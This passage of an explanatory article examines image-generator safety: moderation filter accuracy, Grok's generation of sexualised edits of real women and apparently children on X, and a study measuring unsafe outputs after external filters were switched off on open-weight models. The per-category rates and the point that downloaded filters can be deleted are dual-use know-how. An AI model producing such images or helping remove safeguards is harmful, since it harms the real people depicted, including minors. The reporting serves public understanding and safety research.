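The results are compatible with OpenAI's own figures, which come from a different system. The Moderation API is a general tool for outside developers, while ChatGPT's image products use a larger monitoring model trained to reason about the company's image policies. In the test of Images 2.0, that monitor alone caught 87.3% of the violating images in instant mode. A small company that builds an image app around a ready-made filter can't assume it will get the same protection.

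### Grok and the choice of policy

An accurate filter helps only if the company decides to block the content. Zhang and colleagues note that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a "Spicy" mode that can generate sexual videos. At the end of December 2025, people began using Grok on the social network X to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less.

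The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it didn't have the users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented or how revealing the original photographs had been. The estimate therefore isn't a count of illegal images, but it would be a serious failure if even a small fraction of the 3 million were illegal.

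X responded within weeks. It first allowed only paying users to generate images in public replies, then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A company can tighten or loosen an output filter or a product rule that quickly.

### Filters that users can remove

X could impose new rules because it controlled the service, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete its output filter.

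Giakoumoglou and colleagues switched off the external filters on all five models in their study, which gives an idea of how much protection is left without those filters. Two of the models were community versions advertised as able to make explicit images. The table shows how often people judged that an image contained the harm requested in its prompt.

| Type of prompt | Unsafe images, all five models | FLUX.1 [dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
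|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| Sexual content | 48% | 66% | 36% |
| Hate speech | 46% | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 44% | 36% | 66% |
| Self-harm | 34% | 60% | 58% |

With ordinary news captions as prompts, at least 96% of the images were safe in every category. The models had little built-in resistance to gore and rather more to sexual content, which fits developers' emphasis on removing nudity from training data. But the harmful images were often unconvincing. People rated 31% of FLUX.1 [dev]'s harmful images as clearly realistic, compared with 63% of its safe ones. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they rated only 2% of the harmful images as clearly realistic.

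The abstract describes the community versions as particularly vulnerable to sexual prompts, but in the human ratings FLUX.1 [dev], a standard model, produced sexual content more often than either of them. The claim does fit the results from OpenAI's Moderation API on the full set of images. For sexual prompts, the API flagged 46% and 33% of the community models' images but only about 10% of each standard model's. It missed most of the sexual images in the human-rated sample, so it may have caught only the most explicit ones. The human ratings cover just 50 images per model for each type of prompt, too few to rank the models reliably.

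A removable filter still has some use, because a business that runs a public image service on an open-weight model has good reasons to keep it, including the licence, the law and its reputation.
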